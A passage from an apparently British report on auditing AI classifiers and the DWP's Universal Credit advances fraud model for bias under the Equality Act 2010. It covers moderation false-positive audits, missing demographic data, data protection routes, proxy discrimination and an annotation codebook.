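
Companies also use moderation services to filter what chatbots write. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues tested five such services, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024). They used seven datasets, which included film and television content. They looked only at harmless text and divided the false positive rate for text about each group by the rate for the whole dataset. A result of 2 means that the service flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in the dataset as a whole.

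Seven of the nine groups had results above 1: women, men, LGBT people, White people, non-White people, non-Christians and disabled people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, and text about non-Christians as hateful or violent. An audit that looked only at a "hate" score would therefore miss many of the wrongly flagged texts about disabled people.

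General-purpose language models can also moderate content if instructed to look for hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared four of these models with two specialised moderation services and Perspective. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with set phrases. The average score for hateful sentences was 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.72 for disability and 0.60 for age. These averages are hard to compare because the list of groups includes both neutral names and slurs, and a category with more slurs will probably score higher.

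The systems also scored the same sentences differently. Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.97, while GPT-4o gave them 0.59. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the targeted group, while other systems gave more weight to the praise. A website that changes supplier may therefore change its moderation policy unintentionally.

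*Policy Over Purpose*, published in November 2026, tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way. About 59% were reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service were right more often than a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be, and only after the researchers added definitions of the two uses to the systems' instructions. Agreement with the community's judgments was worst for the N-word, where almost every system did worse than chance.

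Definitions helped some systems for the wrong reason. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, improved because it became more lenient towards all the posts, including the derogatory ones. The audit was also a hard test for WildGuard, which was designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

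### The groups tested and the Act

The table compares the group labels in three of these audits with the *Equality Act 2010*. Numbers in brackets show how many groups a category contains.

| | Hartmann and colleagues, 2025 | Proebsting and colleagues | Fasching and Lelkes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | None | None | Age (5) |
| **Disability** | Disability | Disability | Disabilities (13) |
| **Gender reassignment** | Within LGBTQIA+ | Within LGBT | No category of its own |
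| **Marriage and civil partnership** | None | None | None |
| **Pregnancy and maternity** | None | None | None |
| **Race** | Asian, Black, Latinx, Jewish | White, non-White | Race (20) |
| **Religion or belief** | Muslim, Jewish | Christian, non-Christian | Religion (13) |
| **Sex** | Female | Women, men | Gender (9) |
| **Sexual orientation** | Within LGBTQIA+ | Straight, LGBT | Sexual orientation (8) |
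| **Mostly or wholly outside the Act** | None | None | Class (10), education (9), ideology (17), immigration status (6), interests (12), occupation (3) |

None of these audits tested marriage and civil partnership or pregnancy and maternity. Only Fasching and Lelkes tested age, and they generated every sentence from set phrases, so these audits provide no evidence of how the services handle real posts about older or younger people.

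The label "LGBTQIA+" combines two protected characteristics, sexual orientation and gender reassignment. In the 2025 swap test, a problem with trans people would be especially easy to miss, because only two of the 12 LGBTQIA+ terms refer specifically to them. Wang and Song avoided this by using HateCheck, which has separate sentences for gay people and trans people. "Jewish" also falls under two characteristics, race and religion or belief, but that overlap comes from the Act itself.

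"Non-White" and "non-Christian" can describe groups under the Act, but they are too broad to be much use in an audit. A low average false positive rate for non-Christians could hide a high rate for Muslims.

Class, education, occupation and immigration status are not protected characteristics under the Act. Ideology is harder to classify because it can include philosophical beliefs, some of which the Act protects. Fasching and Lelkes list animal rights activists under interests, although an activist may well hold a protected belief.

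The lists also reflect where the researchers work. Bauer and colleagues left Sikhs off their Dutch list, considering them irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands. The 2025 audit's eight groups include neither Sikhs nor Irish Travellers, and a British audit would need both.

### Content about a group and users who belong to it

These audits used target and mention labels, so they can show that a service misses attacks on disabled people or flags harmless posts that name gay people. A platform could use either result to choose a supplier or adjust a threshold. Without person labels, the audits cannot show how often the service flags posts written by disabled or gay people.

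The rate at which a service wrongly flags posts about a group can differ greatly from the rate at which it wrongly flags posts by that group. Suppose a service wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts that name gay people and 1% of all other harmless posts. Gay users name gay people in 5% of their harmless posts, and other users do so in 1% of theirs. The service would then wrongly flag 1.95% of gay users' harmless posts and 1.19% of other users'. The twentyfold gap between kinds of content would produce a gap of about 1.6 times between groups of authors. The size of the gap between authors depends on how often each group writes about the subject, which the audits did not measure.

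A service can also treat authors differently when their posts name no group. In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues read, between 1% and 7% of each service's false positives involved dialect, such as African American English. Swapping identity terms would not detect this, because the posts contain no such terms.

The correct label for a post containing a reclaimed slur may depend on who wrote it. The annotators in *Policy Over Purpose* had to assume that the writer belonged to the group the slur describes, because the posts alone did not show this. The same words from someone outside the group might be abuse.

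Hartmann and colleagues suggest that future research test whether more context, including information about the sender, would reduce these errors. It probably would for reclaimed slurs, but taking the sender's race into account could create a legal problem in Britain. If a platform left up a Black user's post and removed an identical one by a White user, the White user could claim direct race discrimination. The platform could reply that the posts meant different things, so the two users' circumstances were materially different. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that, and the platform would first have to collect data on its users' race.

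## The Universal Credit advances model and the problem of missing data on people

A fairness audit of benefits decisions needs data on claimants' protected characteristics. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits in Great Britain, uses a model to flag requests for early payments of Universal Credit that may be fraudulent. It has tested the model for bias, but it did not have enough data on claimants to test for most of the protected characteristics.

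### What the model does

Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age who are on a low income or out of work. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. If they cannot manage until then, they can ask for an advance, which they repay out of later payments. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

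The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how the model has worked since May 2022. DWP trained it on past claims to score each new request for fraud risk. If the score is above a threshold, payment stops until a caseworker reviews the request. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. Caseworkers also receive some low-risk requests for comparison. Claimants who are refused can ask again.

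An honest claimant who is referred has to find and send extra evidence. DWP puts the median delay at one day, but a median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for advances because they need the money quickly.

### How the 2024 analysis became public

DWP had promised to publish its fairness analyses in its annual report for 2023–24, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. *DWP needs to assess bias* also describes pressure from the charity and the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. The annual report gave only DWP's conclusion that there were no "immediate concerns" about discrimination. DWP withheld the results because it thought publishing them would make the model less effective at controlling fraud.

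Public Law Project obtained a redacted copy of DWP's fairness analysis through a freedom of information request, and the press reported on it in December 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an 11-page document from February 2024. DWP had found statistically significant disparities in referrals and their outcomes for every characteristic it tested: age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The redactions hid which age groups and nationalities the model referred more often, and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others.

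DWP said it had no immediate concerns about the untested characteristics either, because a human makes every decision. A caseworker can prevent a wrong refusal, but by then an honest claimant has had to wait and send more evidence. Computer Weekly also criticised DWP for ignoring automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's output. Automation bias matters less here than in many systems, because the caseworkers do not know which referrals came from the model.

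### What the 2025 assessment found

In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee asked DWP to share the results. DWP briefed the committee's members privately in June, and in July it published a new assessment covering the year to March 2025.

The new assessment uses two ratios to compare each group with the largest group of its kind. The first compares how likely the model was to refer their requests. The second compares how likely those referrals were to be correct, which DWP takes to mean that a caseworker refused to pay. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

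| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16 to 24** | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| **Aged 25 to 34** | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| **Aged 45 to 54** | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| **Aged 55 to 65** | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **Aged 66 or over** | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| **Non-UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
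| **Couples** | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| **People who reported an illness** | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 should be treated with caution because people aged 66 or over made up 0.1% of the data. They can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner.

DWP regards a result as good if both ratios move in the same direction. By that standard, the model worked well for claimants under 35, couples and people who reported an illness, but not for older claimants or non-UK nationals. DWP promised to retrain and retest the model. It also concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it could reasonably keep using the model in the meantime.

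The standard is lenient because it does not measure how many honest people the model refers. DWP has not published the real rates, but suppose that the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44. Suppose also that caseworkers refuse 20 of the 100 and that the other 80 are honest. Under DWP's ratios, the model would then refer 167 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 16 to 24, of which about 127 would be honest. The model passes DWP's test for the youngest claimants, yet it would wrongly refer them about 1.6 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. For people aged 55 to 65, it would do so about three times as often. The model would wrongly refer the youngest group more often than the 35 to 44 group unless caseworkers refused about two thirds or more of the requests referred from the 35 to 44 group.

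Both calculations also assume that the caseworkers are right. If a caseworker refuses an honest claimant who cannot produce the right documents, DWP counts the mistake as a correct referral. This may happen more often to people who have recently moved to Britain. The National Audit Office notes that the model is trained on the outcomes of reviews, so such mistakes could also lead to more referrals of the same kind.

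### Nationality and the characteristics DWP did not test

DWP said age was the only protected characteristic it had been able to test. It included nationality to understand the model better, but said the *Equality Act 2010* mentions nationality without protecting it. This misreads the Act, because section 9 makes nationality part of race, and non-UK nationals can be a racial group. The 2.27 in the table is therefore evidence about race. An honest non-UK claimant could use it to support a claim of indirect discrimination, and DWP would then have to justify the model.

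The savings would be relevant to that justification, but they are modest. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from DWP's most senior official, puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, and that the model is about three times as effective as random checks at finding fraud. A court would also ask whether a less intrusive model, or a higher threshold, could achieve most of the same savings.

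The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit, investigated the model because of concerns about nationality. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the case in August without further action. The finding makes direct discrimination less likely, but indirect discrimination depends on the model's effects, and a model can refer foreign nationals more often without data on their nationality. The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects face no increased risk. This is consistent with DWP's figures only if the gap comes from other nationalities or does not amount to a disadvantage.

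DWP was right to be careful about its other two labels. A "couple" in a Universal Credit claim may be unmarried, and the question about illness covers conditions that do not meet the Act's definition of disability. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* nevertheless says that relationship status, reported illness and nationality are used as proxies for marital status, disability and ethnicity. Such a label can give an early warning, but a reassuring result is less useful because people with serious disabilities could fare badly unnoticed within a large group that mostly reported minor illnesses.

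For the remaining characteristics, DWP relied on an optional equality questionnaire for Universal Credit claimants. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Too few of the claimants the model referred had done so. DWP also said it could not identify any direct proxies for these characteristics. Yet EHRC's *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024) lists Disability Living Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance as proxies for disability, and Maternity Allowance as one for pregnancy and maternity. DWP pays all three benefits. Many disabled people receive neither disability benefit, but DWP could at least have compared those who receive one with everyone else.

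Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. That overstates the problem, since DWP could collect more data. Amnesty's stronger point is that missing data does not excuse DWP from its legal duties.

### What DWP has published since

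In December 2025 DWP published a transparency record titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under a standard that became mandatory for government departments in February 2024. The record describes the human review and refers readers to the July assessment for information on sensitive characteristics. DWP withheld the model's design, its training data and the number of requests it handles, citing an exemption in freedom of information law.

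In July 2026, DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). In August, the IMA was still referring to the fairness assessment from July 2025.

In October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), but she gave no rates. Her reply is consistent with DWP's use of the advances model, which refers requests to caseworkers and not to fraud investigators.

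DWP is also testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews check whether existing claims are correct, and DWP says staff will make all decisions. Any disparities would affect people who already depend on the benefit, and DWP would need the same missing data on protected characteristics to detect them.

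### Why a public body must look for bias anyway

The leading case on the public sector equality duty and automated systems is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the duty because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased.

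The force had a data problem similar to DWP's. To protect privacy, it almost immediately deleted the image of anyone who did not match the watchlist, so it could not know the race or sex of everyone scanned. The court accepted that this information was impossible to obtain, but held that the software might still be biased and needed testing. The manufacturer had also refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data. The judges found the refusal understandable, but held that the force still had a duty it could not delegate. The EHRC cites the case to warn public authorities that they remain responsible when a contractor processes the data.

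The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this was not enough, because the equality duty concerns the steps an authority takes before and while it uses a system, and because people make mistakes too. DWP relies on a similar human check to offer reassurance about the characteristics it has not tested. It has a stronger case than the police did, since it has run two analyses, published one and promised to retrain the model. But *Bridges* requires an authority to take reasonable steps to find out about bias, and DWP has not explained why it could not, for instance, survey a sample of claimants.

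### Asking people

An auditor can get data on people's protected characteristics by asking them, linking records or inferring the characteristics from other data. Asking is usually the most accurate, and for religion, sexual orientation and gender reassignment there is rarely a good alternative. The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023) reports a survey in which 65% of people were comfortable giving the government demographic data to check that services are fair. People were most reluctant to share it with big technology and social media companies, which is a problem for audits of content moderation.

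The main error comes from claimants who do not answer the equality questionnaire. In an invented example, a model wrongly refers 100 of 1,000 honest claimants in one ethnic group (10%) and 50 of 1,000 in another (5%). Four fifths of claimants answer the questionnaire, except among the 100 people wrongly referred in the first group, of whom only 40 answer because they now distrust the department. The auditor therefore calculates a rate of 5.3% for the first group (40 of 760) and 5% for the second (40 of 800), and almost the whole gap disappears. DWP's 70% threshold is a sensible precaution against this, but it would not have helped here, since 76% of the first group answered.

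It is therefore better to ask people for this information before they know the outcome, and to keep their answers from decision-makers. The EHRC advises authorities to explain why they want the information, say whether answering is optional, and not use the information for anything else. Claimants who need money may still feel they have to answer, or fear that an honest answer will count against them.

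### Linking records

An auditor can sometimes fill the gaps from existing records. DWP could check its own disability benefit records, or ask the Office for National Statistics to match claimants with their answers to the 2021 census, which covered ethnic group, religion, sexual orientation and gender identity in England and Wales.

Linking records avoids another questionnaire but introduces its own errors. Matching can fail when names are misspelled or people move house. Anyone who came to Britain after the 2021 census would be missing, including many of the non-UK nationals whom the advances model refers so often. Health and religion can also change in five years. People gave their answers for another purpose and may not expect them to be used to test a fraud model, so the department would need a legal basis for the link and strict limits on who could see the result.

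### Inferring labels from proxies

Software can guess sex from a first name, or ethnic group from a surname and postcode. This costs little, needs nobody's cooperation and produces a label for everyone. But many of the labels are wrong, which usually makes a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 honest applicants in group A and 4% of 1,000 in group B, and the software mislabels a random fifth of each group as the other. The measured rates would be 8.8% for group A and 5.2% for group B, so a gap of six percentage points would appear to be 3.6.

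Errors in ethnicity labels inferred from names are rarely random. A Black Briton called David Williams will probably be labelled "White", and a woman who has taken her husband's Polish surname may also be mislabelled. If the model treats people with distinctive names worse than others in the same ethnic group, these labels will exaggerate the gap for the group as a whole.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and reported in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that some tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names or applications instead of asking for them. The inferred data was not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and companies had often processed it without a lawful basis and without the candidates' knowledge. Some tools also let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics,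 which shows how labels collected for a fairness test can be misused. The companies accepted nearly all of the ICO's almost 300 recommendations in full.

The UK government report recommends only limited use of proxies. A proxy can be more accurate than the true characteristic when the proxy itself causes the bias. If a fraud filter penalises surnames common among Irish Travellers, an auditor should compare people by surname, because some of the people harmed are not Travellers. The report also supports methods that draw conclusions about areas or groups without labelling individuals. Otherwise, it advises using proxies only where no better alternative is realistic, and says asking people directly is the best option for many organisations.

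### Data protection rules for bias testing

Data protection law allows organisations to collect data on protected characteristics under certain conditions, although some organisations believe it forbids this. Data on any of the nine characteristics is personal data, so any test needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, such as a public body's official functions. Data on all of them except age, sex, and marriage and civil partnership can also be special category data, which needs a further condition under Article 9. According to the EHRC, inferring special category data from a proxy counts as processing it in most cases, so auditors who infer it must usually meet the same conditions.

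| Route for special category data | Main requirement | Main limit for a bias test |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit consent** | People agree clearly and freely | Benefit claimants and job applicants may not feel free to refuse |
| **Equality monitoring** (Data Protection Act 2018, Schedule 1, paragraph 8) | The data is necessary to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups | Covers only race, beliefs, health and sexual orientation; no use in decisions about an individual |
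| **Research and statistics** (Schedule 1, paragraph 4) | The work is in the public interest and has safeguards | The results cannot support decisions about an individual |
| **Statutory and government purposes** (Schedule 1, paragraph 6) | The data is necessary for an official function and there is a substantial public interest | Mainly useful to public bodies |

The equality monitoring condition is the obvious choice for most audits because it does not require consent. The organisation must have a written policy on handling the data, must stop using a person's data within a reasonable time if that person objects in writing, and may not process the data in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Under this condition, an employer may use candidates' ethnicity to test a recruitment tool, but may not feed each candidate's ethnicity into the tool to correct their score.

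The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, did not create a special permission for bias testing. The EU's AI Act has one, subject to strict conditions. The UK Act did add a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which organisations no longer have to weigh their interests against people's rights, but bias testing is not on the list. The equality monitoring condition remains, so the advice from 2023 and 2024 is still sound on this point.

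The 2025 Act also defines statistical purposes as work that produces aggregate results and does not feed into decisions about the people concerned. Many audits fit this description, though they must still be in the public interest if they use special category data. The Act relaxes the restrictions on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, if organisations offer safeguards such as the chance to contest the decision. More organisations may automate decisions as a result, which would increase the need for audits. The stricter rules now apply mainly to decisions based on special category data, which gives organisations a further reason to keep audit labels out of the systems that make decisions.

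### Is sex special category data?

The Services Code states that sex should be treated as special category data. This is disputed because Article 9 does not list sex, as the EHRC's own 2024 guidance says. The EHRC cannot add to the list. The 2025 Act gives ministers the power to add categories by regulations, and that power would be unnecessary if a code of practice could add them.

The best argument for the EHRC's position concerns trans people. If an organisation records that a person who lives as a woman was male at birth, it has in effect recorded that she is trans, and the EHRC regards data on transgender status as special category data. An organisation that asks about sex at birth usually cannot know in advance whose answers will reveal this, so it may be prudent to protect all the answers equally well. That does not make every record of a person's sex special category data.

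The equality monitoring condition does not mention sex. If sex were special category data, an auditor testing whether a system disadvantages women could not use that condition, the most convenient route, and would need consent or one of the other conditions. An auditor can avoid most of the difficulty by using an ordinary lawful basis for sex, protecting the data as securely as special category data, and meeting the equality monitoring condition for any separate question on trans status.

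### Can a proxy be direct discrimination?

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) challenges the usual assumption that biased algorithms discriminate indirectly because few organisations feed race or sex into a model. The distinction matters because an organisation can justify indirect discrimination but, except for age, generally cannot justify direct discrimination.

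A criterion can be directly discriminatory without naming a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim for free at its pool. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The House of Lords ruled by three to two that this was direct discrimination because pension age depended on sex, even though the council had only meant to help pensioners.

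Machine learning can find such criteria without anyone choosing them. An experimental recruitment tool at Amazon learned to mark down applications from graduates of two all-women's colleges and applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A model could also combine several harmless-looking pieces of data into a criterion that matches a protected group exactly. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that these cases can be direct discrimination. They also note that the law already covers human decisions influenced by unconscious prejudice, and suggest that it may cover models trained on such decisions.

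One reply is that a proxy must match the protected characteristic exactly. In *Taiwo*, immigration status did not match nationality closely enough because some foreign nationals are not subject to immigration control, and most proxies in real models are much looser. Living in a particular postcode may raise the odds that a person is Bangladeshi, but people of many backgrounds live there. Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument therefore probably covers a small share of biased models. It is strongest for features that only members of one group can have, such as a degree from a women's college, even though most women do not have one.

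Another objection is that a model has no reasons of its own, so nobody has treated the applicant badly *because* she is a woman. *James* largely answers this, since the Lords looked at the criterion the council applied and did not require a discriminatory motive. It is harder to answer the practical objection that, if a court classed every close proxy as direct discrimination, an organisation could not defend even a small effect in a model with large benefits, such as one that detects disease. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would answer that the law treats human decisions the same way, and that an organisation should not gain a defence by delegating those decisions to software.

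In the EHRC's 2026 Services Code, a council that adds fraud checks in one postcode may discriminate indirectly. A holiday company that uses a list of surnames to keep out Irish Travellers discriminates directly, even though the list is an inexact proxy. The difference is that the company used the surnames because it wanted to exclude Travellers. Neither example covers a model that learns by itself to penalise the same surnames, which is where guidance is most needed.

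The Dutch benefits scandal shows how close such proxies can come to race itself. Tax authorities in the Netherlands wrongly accused up to 26,000 people of child benefit fraud, and the EHRC reports that their systems had used nationality, surnames ending in "-ic" and donations to mosques as signs of possible fraud. The Dutch human rights institute nevertheless found *indirect* race discrimination in its first three rulings on individual complaints. An English court could reach a different result on the same facts, especially if officials had chosen the signs themselves.

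An auditor's first step is to test each input for a link with a protected characteristic. The EHRC gives the example of a fraud model that relies on carers' days off work, which may lead it to target women. An outside auditor cannot test the advances model this way because DWP withholds its inputs. A discrimination claim might still succeed, since section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010* shifts the burden of proof to the organisation once there are facts from which a court could conclude that it discriminated.

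### Groups that the law does not name

A model can also mistreat a group that has no link with any protected characteristic. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, gives examples such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens", and unnamed groups that the model defines by patterns in clicks or mouse movements. An advances model might, hypothetically, refer people more often if they apply after midnight on an old phone. Those people could all be honest, and no question on an equality form would identify them.

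Wachter accepts that these groups differ from those discrimination law traditionally protects. They have no shared history of oppression, and their members usually do not know they belong to them. But she argues that they deserve protection because of their effect on people's lives. A claimant cannot change a characteristic that she does not know about, cannot understand or did not choose, and that may shift whenever someone retrains the model. In practice it is as fixed for her as her age, and Wachter calls this artificial immutability.

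This idea would be hard to fit into the Equality Act. The Act's list of protected characteristics is closed, and a general ban on disadvantaging groups created by a model would cover almost any automated decision, because every model sorts people into groups. Indirect discrimination already applies where such a group overlaps with a protected one. For example, people who apply after midnight may include many women who care for children during the day, and a woman among them could bring a claim if the data showed this. For public bodies, Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights might cover slightly more groups because it includes an open-ended "other status", although a group that exists only inside a model would be an unusual use of that category.

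The UK GDPR fits Wachter's examples better, because it requires organisations to process personal data fairly, whatever group a person is in. An auditor can also look for groups like Wachter's without labels for protected characteristics, by searching for combinations of model inputs with an unusually high false positive rate. DWP could do this with the data it already holds, because caseworkers record the outcome of every referral and review a random sample of low-risk requests.

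## Building audit labels from the legal definitions: a worked example

A social network rarely knows its users' religion or ethnic group, so an audit of its hate speech classifier usually has to start from the posts. Suppose a platform established in Great Britain hides every post its classifier scores above a threshold, and asks an auditor whether the classifier is fair. The auditor has to turn that into a legal question, choose labels that fit the question and check that annotators apply them consistently.

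### The question and the list

The platform has duties under two statutes, and each needs a different test. The Online Safety Act requires it to protect children from abuse that targets certain characteristics. To test this, the auditor takes harmful posts with target labels and calculates how often the classifier misses abuse of each group. The Equality Act 2010 forbids the platform from discriminating against its users, for instance by hiding trans users' harmless posts more often than other people's. A proper test of this needs person labels, which are hard to get. Without them, the auditor can take harmless posts with mention labels and calculate how often the classifier hides posts that name each group, but this is weaker evidence.

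Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down a specific question, such as "Does the classifier hide harmless posts that name trans people more often than harmless posts that name men or women and don't mention anyone being trans?" This specifies the type of error, the group and the reference group, which "Is the classifier biased?" leaves open. It also roughly follows the Act, which compares trans people with people who are not trans.

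The characteristics an auditor labels depend on the question the audit is testing. An audit of the duty to children uses the six characteristics in section 62 of the Online Safety Act, *Priority content that is harmful to children*. An audit of discrimination against users uses the Equality Act's nine characteristics except marriage and civil partnership, which the rules on services leave out. An auditor testing both can label the posts once from the longer list and count only the section 62 labels for the duty to children.

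Annotators should also record the group itself, such as "Sikhs" or "pensioners". This takes seconds and lets the auditor reclassify posts later. If a higher court ruled that ethnic origins never include caste, the auditor could remove posts about caste from the race results without anyone rereading them.

### The codebook

The table gives a short entry for each label. It splits religion or belief in two because section 62 covers only religion.

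| Label | Apply it to posts about people because of | Do not apply it to | In section 62? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | An age group, whether the post gives a number, a birth year or a word such as "pensioner" | "Childish" and similar words about behaviour | No |
| **Disability** | Any physical or mental impairment; add a note if it is minor or short-lived | Weight, unless the post mentions a medical condition; "psycho" as a general insult | Yes |
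| **Gender reassignment** | Being trans, transitioning or planning to | People described only as non-binary | Yes |
| **Pregnancy and maternity** | Pregnancy, a recent birth or breastfeeding | Mothers in general | No |
| **Race** | Colour, nationality, or ethnic or national origins; add a note for caste | Immigration status alone | Yes |
| **Religion** | Any religion, or having none | Criticism of a doctrine that does not concern its followers | Yes |
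| **Philosophical belief** | A belief that courts have accepted, such as humanism or ethical veganism | Party politics, diets, football teams | No |
| **Sex** | Being a man, woman, boy or girl | A person's transition | Yes |
| **Sexual orientation** | Being gay, lesbian, bisexual or straight | Asexual people | Yes |

For example, the note on disability lets the auditor include a post about a broken leg in the section 62 results but exclude it from the Equality Act results.

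Annotators need more than one line for each label. A full entry for gender reassignment might read:

- **Apply the label** if the post names or describes people as trans, or mocks someone's transition. Apply it as a target label only if the post also attacks them.
- **Include** misgendering that continues after the person has objected.
- **Do not include** people described only as non-binary, gender fluid or agender. Record them in the separate column.
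- **If the post links them to transition**, for example by accusing a non-binary person of "pretending to be a woman", apply the label and fill in the separate column as well.
- **If the post names "LGBTQ+ people"**, apply both gender reassignment and sexual orientation.
- **If you cannot decide**, choose "cannot tell". Do not guess.

The separate column is for groups outside the Act, such as carers, students, poor people and supporters of a political party. Leaving them out of the audit would hide faults that the platform may want to fix under its own rules. Counting them under the nearest characteristic would mislead the platform about its legal position.

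### Several labels on one post

A post can attack a person for being both Black and a woman, so annotators should apply every label that fits. The label totals will then overlap. If 200 posts have the race label, 150 have the religion label and 80 of them have both, the audit covers 270 posts, not 350.

Overlapping labels also let the auditor test combinations. But Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the number of combinations grows quickly and that many subgroups contain too few people for a reliable rate. Nine labels make 36 pairs. If an auditor tested them all at the usual 5% significance level, one or two would probably show a gap by chance even if the classifier treated everyone alike. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, for reasons such as user complaints.

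### Seven hard posts

Every codebook needs rules for the posts that annotators will argue about. The table applies the entries above to seven attacks.

| The post | Target label | Separate column |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims that Jewish people cannot be trusted with money** | Race and religion | |
| **Claims that immigrants are ruining the town** | Race only if it refers to colour, nationality or origin | Immigrants |
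| **Calls non-binary people attention-seekers** | None | Non-binary people |
| **Calls vegans idiots for thinking it wrong to kill animals** | Philosophical belief | |
| **Tells boomers to hurry up and die** | Age | |
| **Calls carers scroungers** | None | Carers |
| **Calls a Sikh man a Muslim terrorist** | Religion, with Muslims as the group | |

**Jewish people.** These posts always get both the race and religion labels, even if they mention only a synagogue or only ancestry. Annotators could rarely tell which the writer had in mind, and the Act protects Jewish people under both. The auditor should also report antisemitic posts on a separate line, so that readers don't mistake the race and religion results for separate findings.

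**Immigrants.** Under *Taiwo*, immigration status is not race, but people often use the word "immigrants" to refer to colour or nationality. Annotators should look for evidence of that use in the post. "Send the immigrants back to Africa" gets the race label, but "stop giving immigrants visas" does not. If the post contains no such evidence, annotators fill in only the separate column. The auditor can then calculate the race results with and without these doubtful posts, and report the difference if it matters.

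The Act can protect ethical veganism as a belief, so the labels distinguish posts that mock vegans for their ethics from posts that mock their diet, such as the taste of vegan cheese. A post that only calls vegans annoying could be either, so it goes in the separate column.

**Boomers.** The EHRC accepts that birth years can define an age group, and gives "people born in 1952" as an example. Baby boomers were born between 1946 and 1964, so the word refers to people now aged roughly 62 to 80. But many users say "OK boomer" to anyone with old-fashioned opinions, including people of 30. A post that uses the word this way gets a mention label for age, and a target label only if it also demeans older people.

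Abuse of carers normally goes in the separate column. But a post that abuses a mother because her son is disabled targets disability, even if it insults only her, and the codebook should include that example next to the general rule.

The post attacking a man wrongly taken for a Muslim gets the same target label as it would if he were a Muslim. Annotators should not label it as an attack on Sikhs unless it also insults Sikhs. If the platform had person labels, the man's label would be Sikh, and it would rightly differ from the post's target label.

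### Do the annotators agree?

At least two annotators should label the same sample of posts without consulting each other. The share of posts on which they agree is a poor measure, because two people who hardly ever use a label will agree on nearly every post. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

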